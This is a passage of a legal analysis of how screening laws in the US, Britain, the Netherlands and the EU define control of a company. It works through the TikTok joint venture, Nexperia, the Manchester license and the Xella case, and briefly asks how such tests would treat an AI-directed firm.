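- ByteDance owns the recommendation algorithm and licenses it to the joint venture.
- The joint venture retrains the algorithm on American users' data, then tests and updates it.
- The joint venture reviews the app's source code and sets the rules on what people may post. Oracle stores the data.
- ByteDance's own American subsidiaries run advertising, marketing and online shopping, and keep the American app compatible with TikTok elsewhere.

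Fortune (2026) observed that the arrangement looks a lot like the plan ByteDance had proposed years earlier. Unlike in that plan, ByteDance has given up majority ownership and the joint venture retrains the algorithm itself. But the arrangement still depends on Americans inspecting a large body of code that ByteDance's engineers wrote.

### Does ByteDance's remaining role meet the statute?

According to the September 2025 order, the deal would give the joint venture control over the algorithm's operation. The wording of the act gives this reading some support, since it prohibits cooperation on the *operation* of an algorithm. If ByteDance had handed over a copy of the code and had no further involvement, the two companies would not obviously be cooperating on the algorithm's operation, even though ByteDance still owned the rights.

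Two technology investors argued the opposite in a March 2026 lawsuit. According to CBS News' *Tech investors sue Trump administration, accusing it of violating TikTok ban* (2026), they claim that the license is itself a relationship that the act prohibits. They also object to Chew's seat on the board and to ByteDance's role in advertising and shopping. The objection to ByteDance's role seems strong even if the license is lawful, because the act covers "any operational relationship".

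Much depends on terms that the companies have not published, including whether ByteDance can end the license, whether it supplies updates, and whether the joint venture may rewrite the code or only retrain it. A licensor that can withdraw a company's main product has a great deal of leverage over that company, even if it holds no shares. Leerssen writes that the missing details make it impossible to say definitively whether the deal is legal.

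A former ByteDance employee has since joined the lawsuit under a pseudonym. According to the amended petition, the joint venture has too few engineers and relies on ByteDance's staff to maintain the app. Its data scientists allegedly work with ByteDance employees, some of them in China, to write searches of American user data, and often send those employees the results. The two companies also allegedly approve new features together, including one that collects users' precise locations. The petitioners want the court to find the deal unlawful, and no court has tested their allegations. It is easier to check the petitioners' claim that both Apple's and Google's app stores list a ByteDance subsidiary as the publisher of the American app.

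In May 2026 the government asked the judges to dismiss the petition on two grounds that don't involve who controls the algorithm. It argued that the investors had filed too late and had no standing to sue, according to MLex's *Trump administration moves to dismiss case over TikTok divestiture deal* (2026).

The fullest official defense of the joint venture's independence concerns a different law, a 2022 act that banned TikTok from government devices. The act covers apps "developed or provided" by ByteDance or by an entity it owns. In an opinion dated July 16, *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026), the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the ban no longer applied. In August, White House budget director Vought (2026) told agencies in *Rescission of M-23-13* that they could use TikTok on their devices.

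One of the opinion's two main reasons is that the joint venture now develops the app, because it is retraining, testing and updating the algorithm. This is not very convincing as a description of the software, because retraining changes what the system has learned about users but not necessarily the code that determines how it learns. A company that retrains someone else's algorithm has adapted it, and may still need the original developer to explain or repair it.

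The other reason is that ByteDance does not own the joint venture, since "own" here means having a controlling stake. The office compared ByteDance with an ordinary minority shareholder, who could not overturn data policies adopted by a majority of the board. It relied partly on the 20 percent limit in the 2024 act, but it did not discuss the license or the act's direction or control test, under which a smaller stake can still be a problem. It also described the venture as "wholly controlled by American interests", although one of the three managing investors is from Abu Dhabi.

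The office took its facts from a letter by the joint venture's own general counsel, and it acknowledged that different facts could cast doubt on its conclusion. According to the letter, ByteDance's outside staff may not "directly" access or retrieve data from the protected system. The former employee alleges that the joint venture's staff run the searches and pass on the results. Both accounts could be true, because the letter does not rule out indirect access.

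Critics found the office's reading of "own" hard to accept. Masnick, Bode and colleagues point out in *tiktok ban*, a collection of posts on the technology site Techdirt, that ByteDance still has its 19.9 percent stake and that users never had to switch to a new app.

In October 2026 Politico reported that American staff still worked regularly with ByteDance's teams on new features and content moderation, and still used ByteDance's messaging software. Menow's *TikTok vendu aux Américains* (2026), a French summary of the investigation, notes that Politico presented no evidence that Chinese authorities controlled the recommendations or were obtaining American users' data. The 2024 act does not require proof of misuse, however, so the cooperation itself could be a violation if the reports are accurate.

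Members of Congress have continued to ask about the algorithm. TikTok withdrew from an event with a House committee in August, and the committee scheduled a public discussion with the company for December 15, 2026, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant, citing The Information. In November, Germany and Austria announced that they wanted European investors to buy most of TikTok's European business. TikTok called the plan "nonsense". Leerssen points out that Europe has no equivalent law that could force a sale.

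### The algorithm as a channel for control

Congress focused the 2024 act on ByteDance's power over TikTok's algorithm. All three of the act's tests for control require a foreign person or company, so an algorithm cannot meet any of them, however many decisions it makes. The act's ban on operational relationships concerns dealings between the American business and its former affiliates.

The act treats software as a means by which a foreign company can exercise control, never as the controller. Suppose ByteDance had given the joint venture the complete algorithm, with all the rights to it, and then ended all contact. The sale would have satisfied the act even if the algorithm had gone on choosing the same videos for the same people, because no foreign company could have used it to reach American users or their data. The act would also not apply to an identical algorithm that an American company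 had written for its own app.

TikTok's algorithm also did less than an AI system that runs a company would. Its ranking of videos was important to the business, but people still set the budget and appointed the executives. The case therefore supports treating a company's software supplier as a possible controller, even if the supplier owns few or no shares. If an AI system directed a company and no outside supplier could change it or switch it off, officials applying the 2024 act's tests would have no one to identify as the controller.

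## One owner tested under British and Dutch law in the Nexperia case

Nexperia is a Dutch company that makes simple chips for other manufacturers, more than 110 billion a year by its own count. The chips help run headlights, airbags and anti-lock brakes in cars. Wingtech, an electronics company listed in Shanghai, has owned Nexperia since 2019 through a Hong Kong holding company, Yuching. Zhang Xuezheng, Wingtech's founder and controlling shareholder, was also Nexperia's chief executive until a Dutch court suspended him in October 2025.

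In 2022 the British government used an investment screening law to order Nexperia to sell a factory in Wales. Nobody was buying Nexperia in 2025, so the Dutch authorities relied on other laws. A minister used an old law about emergency supplies to restrict what Nexperia could do with its assets, and the Dutch court used ordinary company law to take away Zhang's job and nearly all of Wingtech's votes.

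### What counts as control of a company in Britain

Britain's screening law is the *National Security and Investment Act 2021*, which took full effect on January 4, 2022. The government can review a "trigger event", which takes place when a person gains control of a company, some other organization or an asset. To gain control of a company, the person must acquire a right or interest in it, or in relation to it, with at least one of these results:

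- the person's share of the company rises above 25 percent, rises above 50 percent, or reaches 75 percent;
- the person's share of the votes crosses one of the same thresholds;
- the person has enough votes to pass or block any class of resolution governing the company's affairs;
- the person becomes able "materially to influence the policy" of the company.

The first two tests use fixed thresholds, of a kind the Treasury Department refused to write into the American definition. Under these tests, an investor can also gain control of the same company more than once. A shareholder who goes from 20 percent to 30 percent gains control, and gains it again on reaching 51 percent.

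The fourth test, material influence, is a lower threshold than control in the American sense, because the investor only has to be able to affect the company's policy, not dictate it. The UK government's *National Security and Investment Act guidance on acquisitions* (2023) gives the example of an investor who acquires the right to appoint board members and so can influence the company's strategy. The 13 percent investor in the Treasury's example did not have control, but it might have material influence in Britain if its director could sway the rest of the board.

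As in the United States, who must file depends partly on the fixed numbers. A buyer must notify the government in advance if it passes one of the first three tests and the company works in a field the government has specified. Material influence alone does not require a notice, so the government may have to discover those deals itself. It can call in a deal that may create a risk to national security, whether the deal has already closed or the parties are still considering it.

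Some agreements give an investor the right to do something later, such as buy more shares. The Act does not automatically treat these agreements as plans to gain control. Officials must consider all the circumstances, including how likely the investor is to use the right.

The Act has no equivalent of the American "foreign person". *UK national security and investment control regime*, by the law firm Ashurst, notes that the rules apply equally to British and foreign investors. A buyer's nationality can still affect how dangerous officials think a deal is, but they do not have to establish it before reviewing the deal. That would remove one obstacle to using the Act on an AI-directed firm with only domestic shareholders, but the Act still requires a person who acquires something.

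### Control of an asset and the Manchester license

The British rule on assets is further removed from ownership than anything in the American control rules. The Act covers land, movable property, and ideas, information or techniques with economic value, such as trade secrets, databases, source code, algorithms and software. A person gains control of an asset by acquiring a right or interest that lets them use it, or direct how others use it, more than they could before. Using an asset includes altering, manipulating or destroying it.

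The government applied this rule in July 2022 to a University of Manchester license for SCAMP-5 and SCAMP-7, camera chips the university had developed that process images on the chip itself. According to eeNews Europe's *UK blocks Chinese vision sensing technology deal*, the developers had demonstrated speeds of up to 100,000 frames per second, and the chips could do simple tasks using less than a thousandth of a watt.

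The license would have let a Chinese company, Beijing Infinite Vision Technology, use the university's intellectual property to develop, test, manufacture and sell products. These terms appear in *Publication of notice of final order* (2022) from BEIS, the business department, which then ran the screening system. Kwasi Kwarteng, the minister in charge, blocked the deal because the technology had military as well as civilian uses. Hogan Lovells' *Blocked* (2022) reports that this was the first deal the government had stopped under the Act.

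The deal would not have transferred any shares, and the university would presumably have kept and continued to use its technology. But the Chinese company would also have been able to use the technology, and under the Act that was enough to give the company control of the asset. A license alone would not have brought the company under the American control rules.

The asset rule is worded so broadly that a business gains control of an accounting program by licensing it, because the license lets the business use the program. The Act exempts most purchases that individuals make for private purposes, but otherwise the government relies on the national security condition to exclude harmless deals. Several people can also control the same asset at once. If the rule applied to TikTok's algorithm, the American joint venture would have gained control by licensing it, even though ByteDance still owned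 it. But under the rule, as under the American act on TikTok, the algorithm itself never counts as the controller.

### The sale of Newport Wafer Fab

Newport Wafer Fab was a factory in South Wales that processed wafers, the thin discs on which manufacturers make many chips at once. Nexperia already owned 14 percent of it and bought the other 86 percent on July 5, 2021, six months before the Act took full effect. The government called in the purchase on May 25, 2022.

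According to Debevoise's *UK Government Prohibits Third Deal* (2022), the government extended its initial 30-day review by 45 days, then by four weeks, and on October 3 indefinitely. Three ministers ran the business department during those months, which reportedly contributed to the delay. On November 16, 2022, the government ordered Nexperia to sell at least 86 percent of the factory. This was the first time the government had used its retrospective powers to unwind a completed company purchase, according to Arnold & Porter's *UK Government Unwinds Chinese Acquisition of Welsh Wafers* (2022).

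Control was easy to establish because Nexperia's stake had risen from below 75 percent to 100 percent. BEIS's *Publication of notice of Final Order* (2022) cites only the 75 percent threshold and does not mention Wingtech or China. An American official would have had to show that a foreign person was acquiring the factory, but the British government could assess the risks without showing this.

It identified two risks. First, Nexperia might restart work at Newport on compound semiconductors, which are chips made from materials other than plain silicon, and the resulting know-how could undermine British capabilities. Second, the factory was close to a group of chip companies and researchers in South Wales. Nexperia might gain access to their expertise, and its links with them might keep them from working on future projects relevant to national security.

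Nexperia (2022) called the decision disproportionate. It said that two earlier government reviews had found no substantive concerns, and that officials had never visited the site or discussed its proposals. Nexperia had offered not to work on compound semiconductors and to give the government "direct control and participation in the management" of the factory. The promise about compound semiconductors would have dealt with the first risk if officials trusted Nexperia to keep it. It is less clear that either offer would have dealt with the second, since the factory would still have had the same owner and neighbors.

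Nexperia said it would appeal, but it later sold the factory to Vishay, an American maker of electronic components.

### Pressure on Nexperia in the Netherlands

The loss of Newport worried Nexperia's managers in the Netherlands. In late 2023, they asked the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs for help in getting other governments to recognize Nexperia as a Dutch company, according to *Dutch government intervened to safeguard continuity of Nexperia* (van Gerven, 2025). Zhang resisted some of the measures this would have required.

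In June 2025 American officials warned the Dutch government that Nexperia might lose access to the American market if Zhang remained chief executive, according to court papers described in Dutch News' *US officials had warned about “problematic” Nexperia in June* (2025). On September 29 it became clear that new American export restrictions would apply to Nexperia as well as to its Chinese parent, and the Dutch minister acted the next day.

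### The minister's order

Vincent Karremans, the Minister of Economic Affairs, issued his order under the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law that lets ministers secure essential goods in preparation for an emergency. The law firm Loyens & Loeff says the government had never used this power before, and describes the order as a ban of up to a year on any changes to Nexperia's assets, intellectual property, operations or staff.

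Karremans gave parliament his reasons in a letter dated November 19, 2025 (Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs, *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken*). He wrote that Zhang had been improperly moving equipment, money and technology to a foreign company outside Nexperia that Zhang controlled and largely owned. He also wrote that there were plans to close or shrink the European factories and research sites once enough had moved. Many European manufacturers relied on Nexperia's chips, so they would have become more dependent on suppliers elsewhere.

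The minister insisted that he had not taken control of Nexperia, because ordinary production and exports could continue and the government was only a supervisor that could block harmful decisions. Under the American definition, though, he probably did have control. CFIUS treats a veto over important matters as control, and the order covered several of the matters CFIUS lists, including transfers of principal assets and changes to factories. The order worked much like a golden share, a special right that lets a government veto named decisions, but it was temporary and Nexperia had never agreed to it.

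The order's legal basis was rather thin. Taylor Wessing (2025) notes that the 1952 act did not specify the powers described in the minister's first letter to parliament or the conditions for using them, so the minister seemed to have considerable discretion. Loyens & Loeff stresses that the order was not investment screening, although the head of the Dutch screening office later joined the management of the unit that supervised the order.

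Karremans suspended the order on November 19, 2025. China had begun to allow exports of Nexperia's chips again, and he saw no sign that the behavior behind the order was continuing. Nexperia still had to tell him if it moved equipment or knowledge between its sites. In a debate in the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, a member of the Volt party accepted that the government had needed to intervene but criticized its messy handling. The member also asked whether the order would have been enough without the court's help. It probably would not have been, because it only let the minister block decisions. He would still have depended on someone else to make good ones, and the order left Zhang in his job.

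### The Enterprise Chamber's rulings

The Enterprise Chamber, a division of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, can order an investigation into how a company is run and impose temporary measures in the meantime. On October 1, 2025, the day after the minister's order, some of Nexperia's directors asked it to investigate the company and suspend Zhang. The Dutch state and the works council, which represents employees, joined the case as interested parties.

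The court first acted the same day, according to Just Auto's *Wingtech takes Nexperia control battle*, and issued further rulings on October 7, 8 and 13. It found well-founded reasons to doubt that Nexperia was pursuing sound policies. The minister's November letter summarizes the concerns as conflicts of interest and self-enrichment by Zhang, danger to the company's finances, and improper attempts to dismiss employees and fellow directors. The judgment was provisional, so the court needed only good reason to investigate, not a finding that Zhang had mismanaged the company.

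The judges suspended Zhang as a director, appointed Guido Dierick as a temporary director with a decisive vote, and transferred every Nexperia share except one to an administrator, the Dutch lawyer Arnold Croiset van Uchelen.

Yuching, the holding company through which Wingtech owns Nexperia, still owns all the shares after the transfer but has temporarily lost its majority of the votes, according to the Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*. The court left one share out of the transfer so that Yuching could attend shareholder meetings and keep receiving information. Yuching's position became similar to that of the pension fund in the imaginary valve company.

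On February 11, 2026, the court ordered a formal investigation and kept all three measures in place. It found that Nexperia had handled a conflict of interest without due care. It also found indications that, under the threat of American sanctions, Zhang had changed the company's strategy without consulting colleagues. Nexperia had stopped following agreements with the ministry, and the powers of European managers had been restricted and their dismissal announced. The judges kept Zhang suspended because Nexperia needed calm and managers who could act without being caught up in the dispute with its shareholder.

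The minister's order and the court's rulings had different legal bases and effects, though people often confuse them, partly because they came a day apart. The minister could stop decisions, while the court replaced the people who made them. The court also said that the minister's order played no role in its February decision. The two were still connected in practice, since the state took part in the court case and Karremans gave the court's measures as one reason he could safely suspend his order.

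### The factory that stopped taking orders

Nexperia makes most of its wafers in Germany and Britain, then ships them to Asia, where other factories cut them into chips and then package and test the chips. The largest of these factories is in Dongguan, in southern China. The head of Nexperia's Chinese business told Yicai Global that about 70 percent of the company's shipments came from there before the dispute (*Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*).

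On October 4, 2025, the Chinese government began requiring export licenses for chips from Nexperia's Chinese sites. Car makers soon ran short of the chips. Honda had to halt production of some vehicles and Mercedes-Benz looked for other suppliers, according to ClickOrlando's *Dutch court orders investigation into chipmaker Nexperia and upholds Chinese CEO's suspension* (2026), an Associated Press report. China relaxed the restrictions after President Trump met Chinese leader Xi Jinping at the end of the month. The first shortage therefore resulted largely from a government decision that China could reverse.

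The other problem lasted much longer. In Nexperia's *Update on company developments* (2025), the head office reported that its Chinese subsidiaries were ignoring its instructions. It said they had refused to pay for wafers, opened bank accounts without permission, and told customers to send payments there. They had also taken the corporate seals. In China a company's seal authenticates its documents, so whoever holds it can often make commitments in the company's name.

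This is the head office's account. The Chinese managers blame the Dutch side for the split, but nobody disputes that Nexperia now operates as two businesses. The head office stopped supplying the Dongguan factory in the usual way and sold some wafers directly to customers instead. It has been adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines to replace what it lost.

The Chinese business also replaced what it had lost. It started looking for other wafers in late 2025, brought in a new type from Chinese manufacturers by the end of March 2026, and began early production with these wafers in July and August. The factory in Wuxi is trying out products that Nexperia normally makes in Malaysia and the Philippines. After employees lost access to their accounts in March, the Chinese business built its own information systems and now holds all the data in them, according to a Wingtech filing reported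 in Global Times' *Chinese court freezes Nexperia-linked assets*.

Neither side can see much of the other's business. Nexperia's head office complained in October 2026 that its requests for financial information about its Chinese subsidiaries had received no substantive response, as Evertiq's *Nexperia says requests for China financial data met no substantive response* (2026) reports. Wingtech's auditor could not verify 57 percent of Wingtech's assets, most of them in parts of Nexperia that Wingtech cannot access, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese court freezes $318 million in Nexperia assets* (2026).

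### Legal control without obedience

On paper, the people the Dutch court put in charge should have been able to run the Dongguan factory. The administrator could vote almost all of Nexperia's shares, and Nexperia wholly owned its main Chinese subsidiaries. An official applying the British thresholds or the American definition would have concluded that the head office controlled those subsidiaries.

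The American definition covers an investor who could give orders but doesn't. It fits less well when a head office gives orders but the managers, the bank and the customers follow someone else's. An official trying to find out who could stop a shipment from Dongguan would have learned more by asking who held the seals, the bank accounts and the computer systems, and who supplied the wafers. An official might have to ask similar questions about a firm whose directors had kept all their formal powers but whose staff and suppliers were used to taking instructions from an AI system.

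The Dutch court achieved a good deal elsewhere. The European and Southeast Asian sites accepted the new leadership, and by November 2025 Karremans saw no sign that Nexperia was still moving technology and equipment out of Europe.

The Chinese managers also had help that most managers would not have, because the Dutch court could not send anyone into a factory in China and a Chinese court was taking Wingtech's side. In May 2026 Wingtech sued Nexperia and three of its executives in Dongguan for 8 billion yuan, about $1.2 billion. In August the Dongguan court froze Nexperia's shares in its main Chinese subsidiaries until August 2029, which prevents the head office from selling or restructuring them. If the factory had been in the Netherlands, a Dutch court could probably have enforced its orders within weeks. The case is therefore better evidence about control across borders than about whether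 staff can defy a company's legal owners at home.

### Wingtech's objections and the state of the inquiry

Wingtech appealed in November 2025. It argued that the court had made its first decisions "in a single day" and that the Dutch state's role made the procedure unfair. According to *Wingtech invites Nexperia custodians to China amid ongoing control dispute* (Saha, 2025), it also complained that the judges had exceeded their remit and relied too heavily on what Nexperia's managers told them. At the hearing in January 2026, Zhang's lawyers presented him as a successful businessman trying to guide the company through geopolitical difficulties. Wingtech has said that a fair inquiry will show it acted in Nexperia's interests.

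The complaint about speed is partly justified. The court removed a chief executive and an owner's votes on the basis of doubts that no one had yet investigated. These measures have now lasted more than a year, which weakens the usual defense that they are temporary.

Wingtech also describes its treatment as expropriation. The court answers that Yuching still owns the shares. That answer became harder to defend in the autumn of 2026, when the court-appointed officials began to look for a permanent solution. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) describes a plan called "Two Circles", which Wingtech says the officials preferred. Wingtech would keep the Chinese companies, and outside investors would take a controlling stake in everything else, leaving Wingtech a minority stake. The officials deny trying to expropriate Wingtech. They say they have not decided to reduce its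 ownership and are not currently preparing to sell a majority stake, but they do intend to ask investors about either a majority or a minority stake.

On November 2 the Dongguan court barred Nexperia and the other defendants from selling or diluting shares in the group, or disposing of certain patents and other assets. Two days later Wingtech disclosed that Nexperia was suing it in Amsterdam for $2 billion, along with Zhang and two of the Chinese subsidiaries. Nexperia alleges that they built a competing supply chain, according to Global Times' *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit*.

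On November 11 the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to stop interfering with Nexperia's business and to withdraw two of its claims in Dongguan within seven days. In one, Wingtech had demanded an end to the investigation, and in the other it had asked for all the shares in Nexperia, free of charge, if the investigation went ahead. According to Wingtech, most of the obligations carry fines of 5 million euros per violation or per day, up to 300 million euros in total. The court concluded that Wingtech was trying to weaken the court-appointed officials, and called this an abuse of law.

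Wingtech plans to appeal, arguing that the ruling interferes with Chinese courts and has no legal effect in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute*. The fines may still matter to Wingtech because it wants its Dutch subsidiary back, but they do not give the head office any more access to the factory in Dongguan.

The investigation the court ordered in February 2026 appears to have produced no public findings by mid-November. The court warned at the start that such inquiries often take more than six months, and it does not normally publish the investigators' report. If the report supports a finding of mismanagement, the judges can impose permanent measures, such as dismissing directors or annulling company decisions. Until then the administrator keeps the votes, unless a party persuades the court to change the arrangement.

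## The European Union's 2026 regulation on influence by any means

Each European Union member state, including the Netherlands, screens investments under its own law, within limits set by EU law. In June 2026 the EU adopted a new screening law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1386* (2026), which replaces a 2019 regulation and applies from January 17, 2028. It requires every member state to screen foreign investments in certain sensitive sectors, and officials can consider influence that an investor gains through contracts, supplies or personal pressure as well as through shares.

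The new regulation also covers purchases that foreign investors make through their companies inside the EU. The EU's highest court had ruled, in a dispute over a Hungarian gravel quarry, that the 2019 regulation did not cover such purchases.

### Xella and the Hungarian quarry

Xella Magyarország, a Hungarian maker of building materials, wanted to buy Janes és Társa, a Hungarian company that extracts gravel, sand and clay. *Check Out My Gravel Pit* (Feldner and Frommelt, 2023) reports that Janes és Társa had 0.52 percent of the national market and 20.77 percent of its local one. Xella was already buying 90 percent of the quarry company's output.

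Reyntjens and Jorna (2023) trace the ownership of the buyer, Xella Magyarország, in *Reading the ECJ's Xella judgment in its constitutional and institutional context*. A German company owned Xella Magyarország, and a Luxembourg company owned the German one. The Luxembourg company belonged indirectly to the top company of the investment group Lone Star, which was registered in Bermuda. The group ultimately belonged to an Irish national.

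Hungary's Minister for Innovation and Technology treated Xella as a foreign investor because of the Bermuda company. He blocked the purchase, saying that foreign ownership of the quarry could endanger the supply of raw materials to local builders. A Budapest court annulled his first decision, partly because it gave no reasons, and he blocked the purchase again in July 2021. Xella went back to the Budapest court, which asked the Court of Justice of the European Union whether EU law allowed the veto.

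Advocate General Tamara Ćapeta, who advised the Court of Justice on the case, thought the 2019 regulation covered a foreign investor that gained control of one EU company through another. Her opinion did not bind the judges, according to the court's press release, *Advocate General’s Opinion in Case C-106/22* (2023).

The judges disagreed with her in July 2023. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-106/22* (2023), the 2019 regulation applied only to investments by companies from outside the EU. Xella Magyarország was a Hungarian company, so the regulation did not cover its investment, even though it was majority-controlled from Bermuda. Feldner and Frommelt explain that the only exception was for artificial arrangements that investors set up to avoid screening.

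The judges then considered the veto under the freedom of establishment, which lets EU companies set up and acquire businesses in other member states. A company's right to this freedom depends on where it has its registered office and which country's law it was formed under, regardless of who its shareholders are. The right normally applies only when a case involves more than one member state, and here one Hungarian company was buying another. The court decided that Xella's German and Luxembourg parent companies made the case sufficiently cross-border, even though they seemed to have no direct role in the purchase. Reyntjens and Jorna call this arguably the most innovative part of the judgment.

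The court also rejected Hungary's claim that the purchase was dangerous. It held that a local supply of gravel was not a "fundamental interest of society", unlike supplies of petroleum, energy or telecommunications. It doubted that the purchase threatened the supply anyway, since Xella already bought most of the output and gravel costs too much to transport for exports to be likely.

The answer to who was buying the quarry depended on how far up the chain of owners one looked. The court looked only at the buyer, a Hungarian company. The Hungarian minister traced the owners as far as Bermuda and found a foreign investor. An official looking for the beneficial owner would have followed the chain to its end and found an EU citizen.

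### How the new regulation closes the gap

The law firm Squire Patton Boggs (2023) advised investors to buy through an EU subsidiary, if they could, when they feared that an authority would overreach. The European Court of Justice's Xella ruling also created a problem for governments that were already screening such purchases. Ianc, Kemp and colleagues, lawyers at Linklaters, write that most national regulators had disregarded the limit to direct investment. CEE Legal Matters' *ECJ gives its judgment in the Xella case* suggests that the ruling left their rules on indirect investment open to challenge.

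The European Commission, the EU's executive body, proposed a new law in January 2024, six months after the judgment. The final version covers investments that a foreign investor makes directly or through a "foreign investor's subsidiary in the Union". Such a subsidiary is a company formed under a member state's law that a foreign investor controls, directly or indirectly. The law firm Gleiss Lutz writes in *New EU FDI Screening Regulation* that this definition closes the "Xella gap".

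Xella Magyarország would probably count as such a subsidiary because the Bermuda company controlled it. The Bermuda company has an Irish owner, but it is a foreign investor because it was formed under Bermudian law. Hungary might still lose the case, because a government that restricts an investment must show a genuine and sufficiently serious threat to a fundamental interest of society, and the new regulation does not make the supply of gravel any more likely to qualify as such an interest.

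### Decisive influence and effective participation

An investment counts as a foreign investment under the regulation only if it enables "effective participation in the management or control" of an EU company. The binding articles do not define control or effective participation. Recital 15, one of the numbered paragraphs before the articles, explains them. Recitals help courts interpret an EU law but have no binding force of their own.

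Under recital 15, decisive influence is enough to give an investor effective participation. An investor has decisive influence if it can "solely or jointly determine the commercial policy" of the company. As in the American rules, several investors can hold this power together. The influence may be *de jure*, resting on a legal right such as a majority of the votes, or *de facto*, existing in practice without such a right. An investor with 35 percent of the votes might have *de facto* decisive influence if the other shareholders rarely voted.

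An investor without decisive influence can still have effective participation if it can "materially impact" the company's commercial policy, behavior or decisions. According to the recital, it might do so through, for example, shareholdings, voting rights, significant board representation, or contracts, "including leverage resulting from supplier relationships". This is close to the British test of material influence, though the British rules do not single out suppliers.

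Suppose a Korean company makes the only valve that fits a German manufacturer's hospital ventilators, and then buys 8 percent of the manufacturer. Its votes would not decide much. But the manufacturer's managers would know that it could delay the valves or raise their price, so they would probably hesitate to oppose it on anything important. An official applying recital 15 could consider the shareholding and the valve supply together.

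ByteDance both owns 19.9 percent of the American TikTok joint venture and licenses to it the software it depends on. If a similar venture existed in Europe, an official would have a good argument that ByteDance could materially affect its decisions, without having to show that the company controlled half the votes.

Recital 15 leaves unclear whether "supplier relationships" also covers a customer's leverage over its supplier. Xella bought 90 percent of the quarry's output and could presumably have hurt the quarry badly by buying elsewhere. The Court of Justice treated those purchases as a reason to think the takeover would change little, but under recital 15 an official might treat them as evidence that Xella already had influence.

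### Who counts as the beneficial owner

The regulation's definition of a beneficial owner extends beyond the person at the top of a chain of shareholders. Article 2(6) covers one or more human beings who meet any of these tests:

- they own or control the foreign investor or the EU company, directly or indirectly;
- they ultimately benefit from the investment;
- someone else makes the investment, or exercises control over it, on their behalf.

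The second test is useful for trusts, in which one party legally owns the property and others receive the money. The third targets investors who act as a front. According to Recital 19, people can also influence an investment by coercing the investor, and the definition should capture the "true holders of influence". The third test may not always do this. A blackmailer can make an investor vote a certain way, but a court might hesitate to say that the investor was acting on the blackmailer's behalf.

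If officials identify no human being, the beneficial owner is the legal person, entity or trust that owns or controls the investor or the EU company, or that ultimately benefits from the investment. According to the recital, officials should choose the one at the highest level they can identify. Officials might find no human being if a company's shares are widely traded on a stock exchange and no individual has a large stake. The regulation does not define "entity", which leaves open whether this fallback could cover an AI system.

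Officials use facts about the beneficial owner mainly to assess risk and to decide whether they must report a deal to the other member states and the Commission. For example, if the beneficial owner is under EU sanctions, officials must report a deal in a sector where screening is compulsory. The beneficial owner's nationality does not determine whether the buyer is a foreign investor.

The definition also doesn't clearly cover a local buyer funded from abroad. If a foreign company gives money to a Spanish citizen, who buys shares in a Spanish company in her own name, she is neither a foreign investor nor a subsidiary. Officials would have to argue that the foreign company made the investment itself, using her as a front. They would have some support, because member states must ensure that their authorities detect and deal with circumvention. The US Treasury Department's example of a secretly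 financed buyer settles the same point more directly.

### Opaque ownership and conduits for influence

Under Article 2(8), an investor has an "opaque ownership structure" if its ownership or control is unclear, concealed or difficult to ascertain. The causes may include complex legal structures, many layers of ownership, or nominee shareholders, who hold shares in their own names on behalf of someone else.

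Officials must take an investor's opaque ownership structure into account when they assess the danger from an investment. They can therefore count their failure to identify an owner against the investor. They can also demand information from anyone in the investor's chain of control, normally within 15 days.

This could be hard on investors with ordinary commercial reasons for complicated arrangements. Gleiss Lutz asks whether the complex fund structures common in private equity could cause concern, and says it is not yet clear how authorities will apply the criterion. Xella's chain of owners ran through at least four jurisdictions, yet officials and lawyers had no trouble following it. A long chain probably does not make ownership opaque if the investor explains it.

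The regulation gives more detail on foreign governments, which can control an investor through ownership, significant funding, special rights such as golden shares, or directors and managers they appoint. If an investor under that kind of control buys into a sector where screening is compulsory, the member state reviewing the deal must notify the others and the Commission within 15 days of the filing.

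Recital 49 departs furthest from company law. Under this recital, officials should examine whether an investor could be a "conduit" through which a foreign government or a non-state actor gains influence over an EU company. Shareholders or directors might pass on that influence through personal relationships, personal or political pressure, threats, or manipulation and deception, none of which need appear in a shareholders' agreement. The regulation does not define "non-state actor", so the term could presumably cover a criminal group or a private company as well as an armed movement.

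The conduit language is in a recital. Article 19, which lists what officials must consider about an investor, has no separate entry for conduits, but the list is not exhaustive and includes whether the investor is likely to pursue a foreign country's policy objectives. Evidence of threats or personal pressure would therefore be relevant to a decision. But officials consider such evidence only when they are already reviewing a foreign investment, so the regulation would not cover a person who influenced a company through threats alone.

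### What the regulation leaves out

A foreign investor must be either a human being who is not a citizen of any member state, or an undertaking or entity organized under the law of a non-EU country. A person with both French and Brazilian citizenship is therefore not a foreign investor, however close their ties to Brazil. The rules cover a company formed in France only if a foreign investor controls it.

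The investor must also make capital available. The Korean valve company in the earlier example would have just as much leverage if it owned no shares, but without an investment there would be nothing to screen. A license like the one Britain blocked at the University of Manchester would probably fall outside the regulation for the same reason. The capital requirement keeps ordinary supply contracts out of screening, but it also excludes some companies that depend heavily on a foreign supplier.

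The regulation also excludes portfolio investments, which are purchases of shares or other securities that an investor makes purely for financial reasons, with no intention of influencing the company's management or control. This exclusion resembles the American one for passive investments, except that the regulation sets no percentage limit.

Member states must require foreign investors to get authorization before completing an investment in an EU company that works in certain fields. These fields include weapons, goods with both civilian and military uses, semiconductors, strategic raw materials, election systems, some AI technologies, and critical parts of transport, energy and digital infrastructure. A "greenfield" investment, in which a foreign investor builds a new facility or sets up a new company, is exempt from this requirement. Member states may still choose to screen greenfield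 investments, whereas the American control rules do not cover them.

### How long officials can review a completed deal

Authorities will also be able to review deals that have already closed. The period depends on whether the investor needed permission first:

- If the investment needed prior authorization and the investor did not file, or filed only after completion, the authority must have at least 24 months from completion to review it. The regulation sets no maximum.
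- If the investment did not need prior authorization, the authority must be able to review it on its own initiative for at least 15 months after completion. Member states can extend this to a maximum of five years. The authority needs grounds to think that the investment may affect security or public order.

The regulation does not require member states to have the power to reopen a deal they have already cleared. Wingtech had owned Nexperia for about six years when the Dutch minister intervened, and he objected to how Zhang was running the company. Because Nexperia makes semiconductors, the regulation would require a foreign buyer to get permission before acquiring it. It would help much less against an owner who got permission and began moving equipment abroad six years later, unless doing so broke conditions imposed in the original decision.

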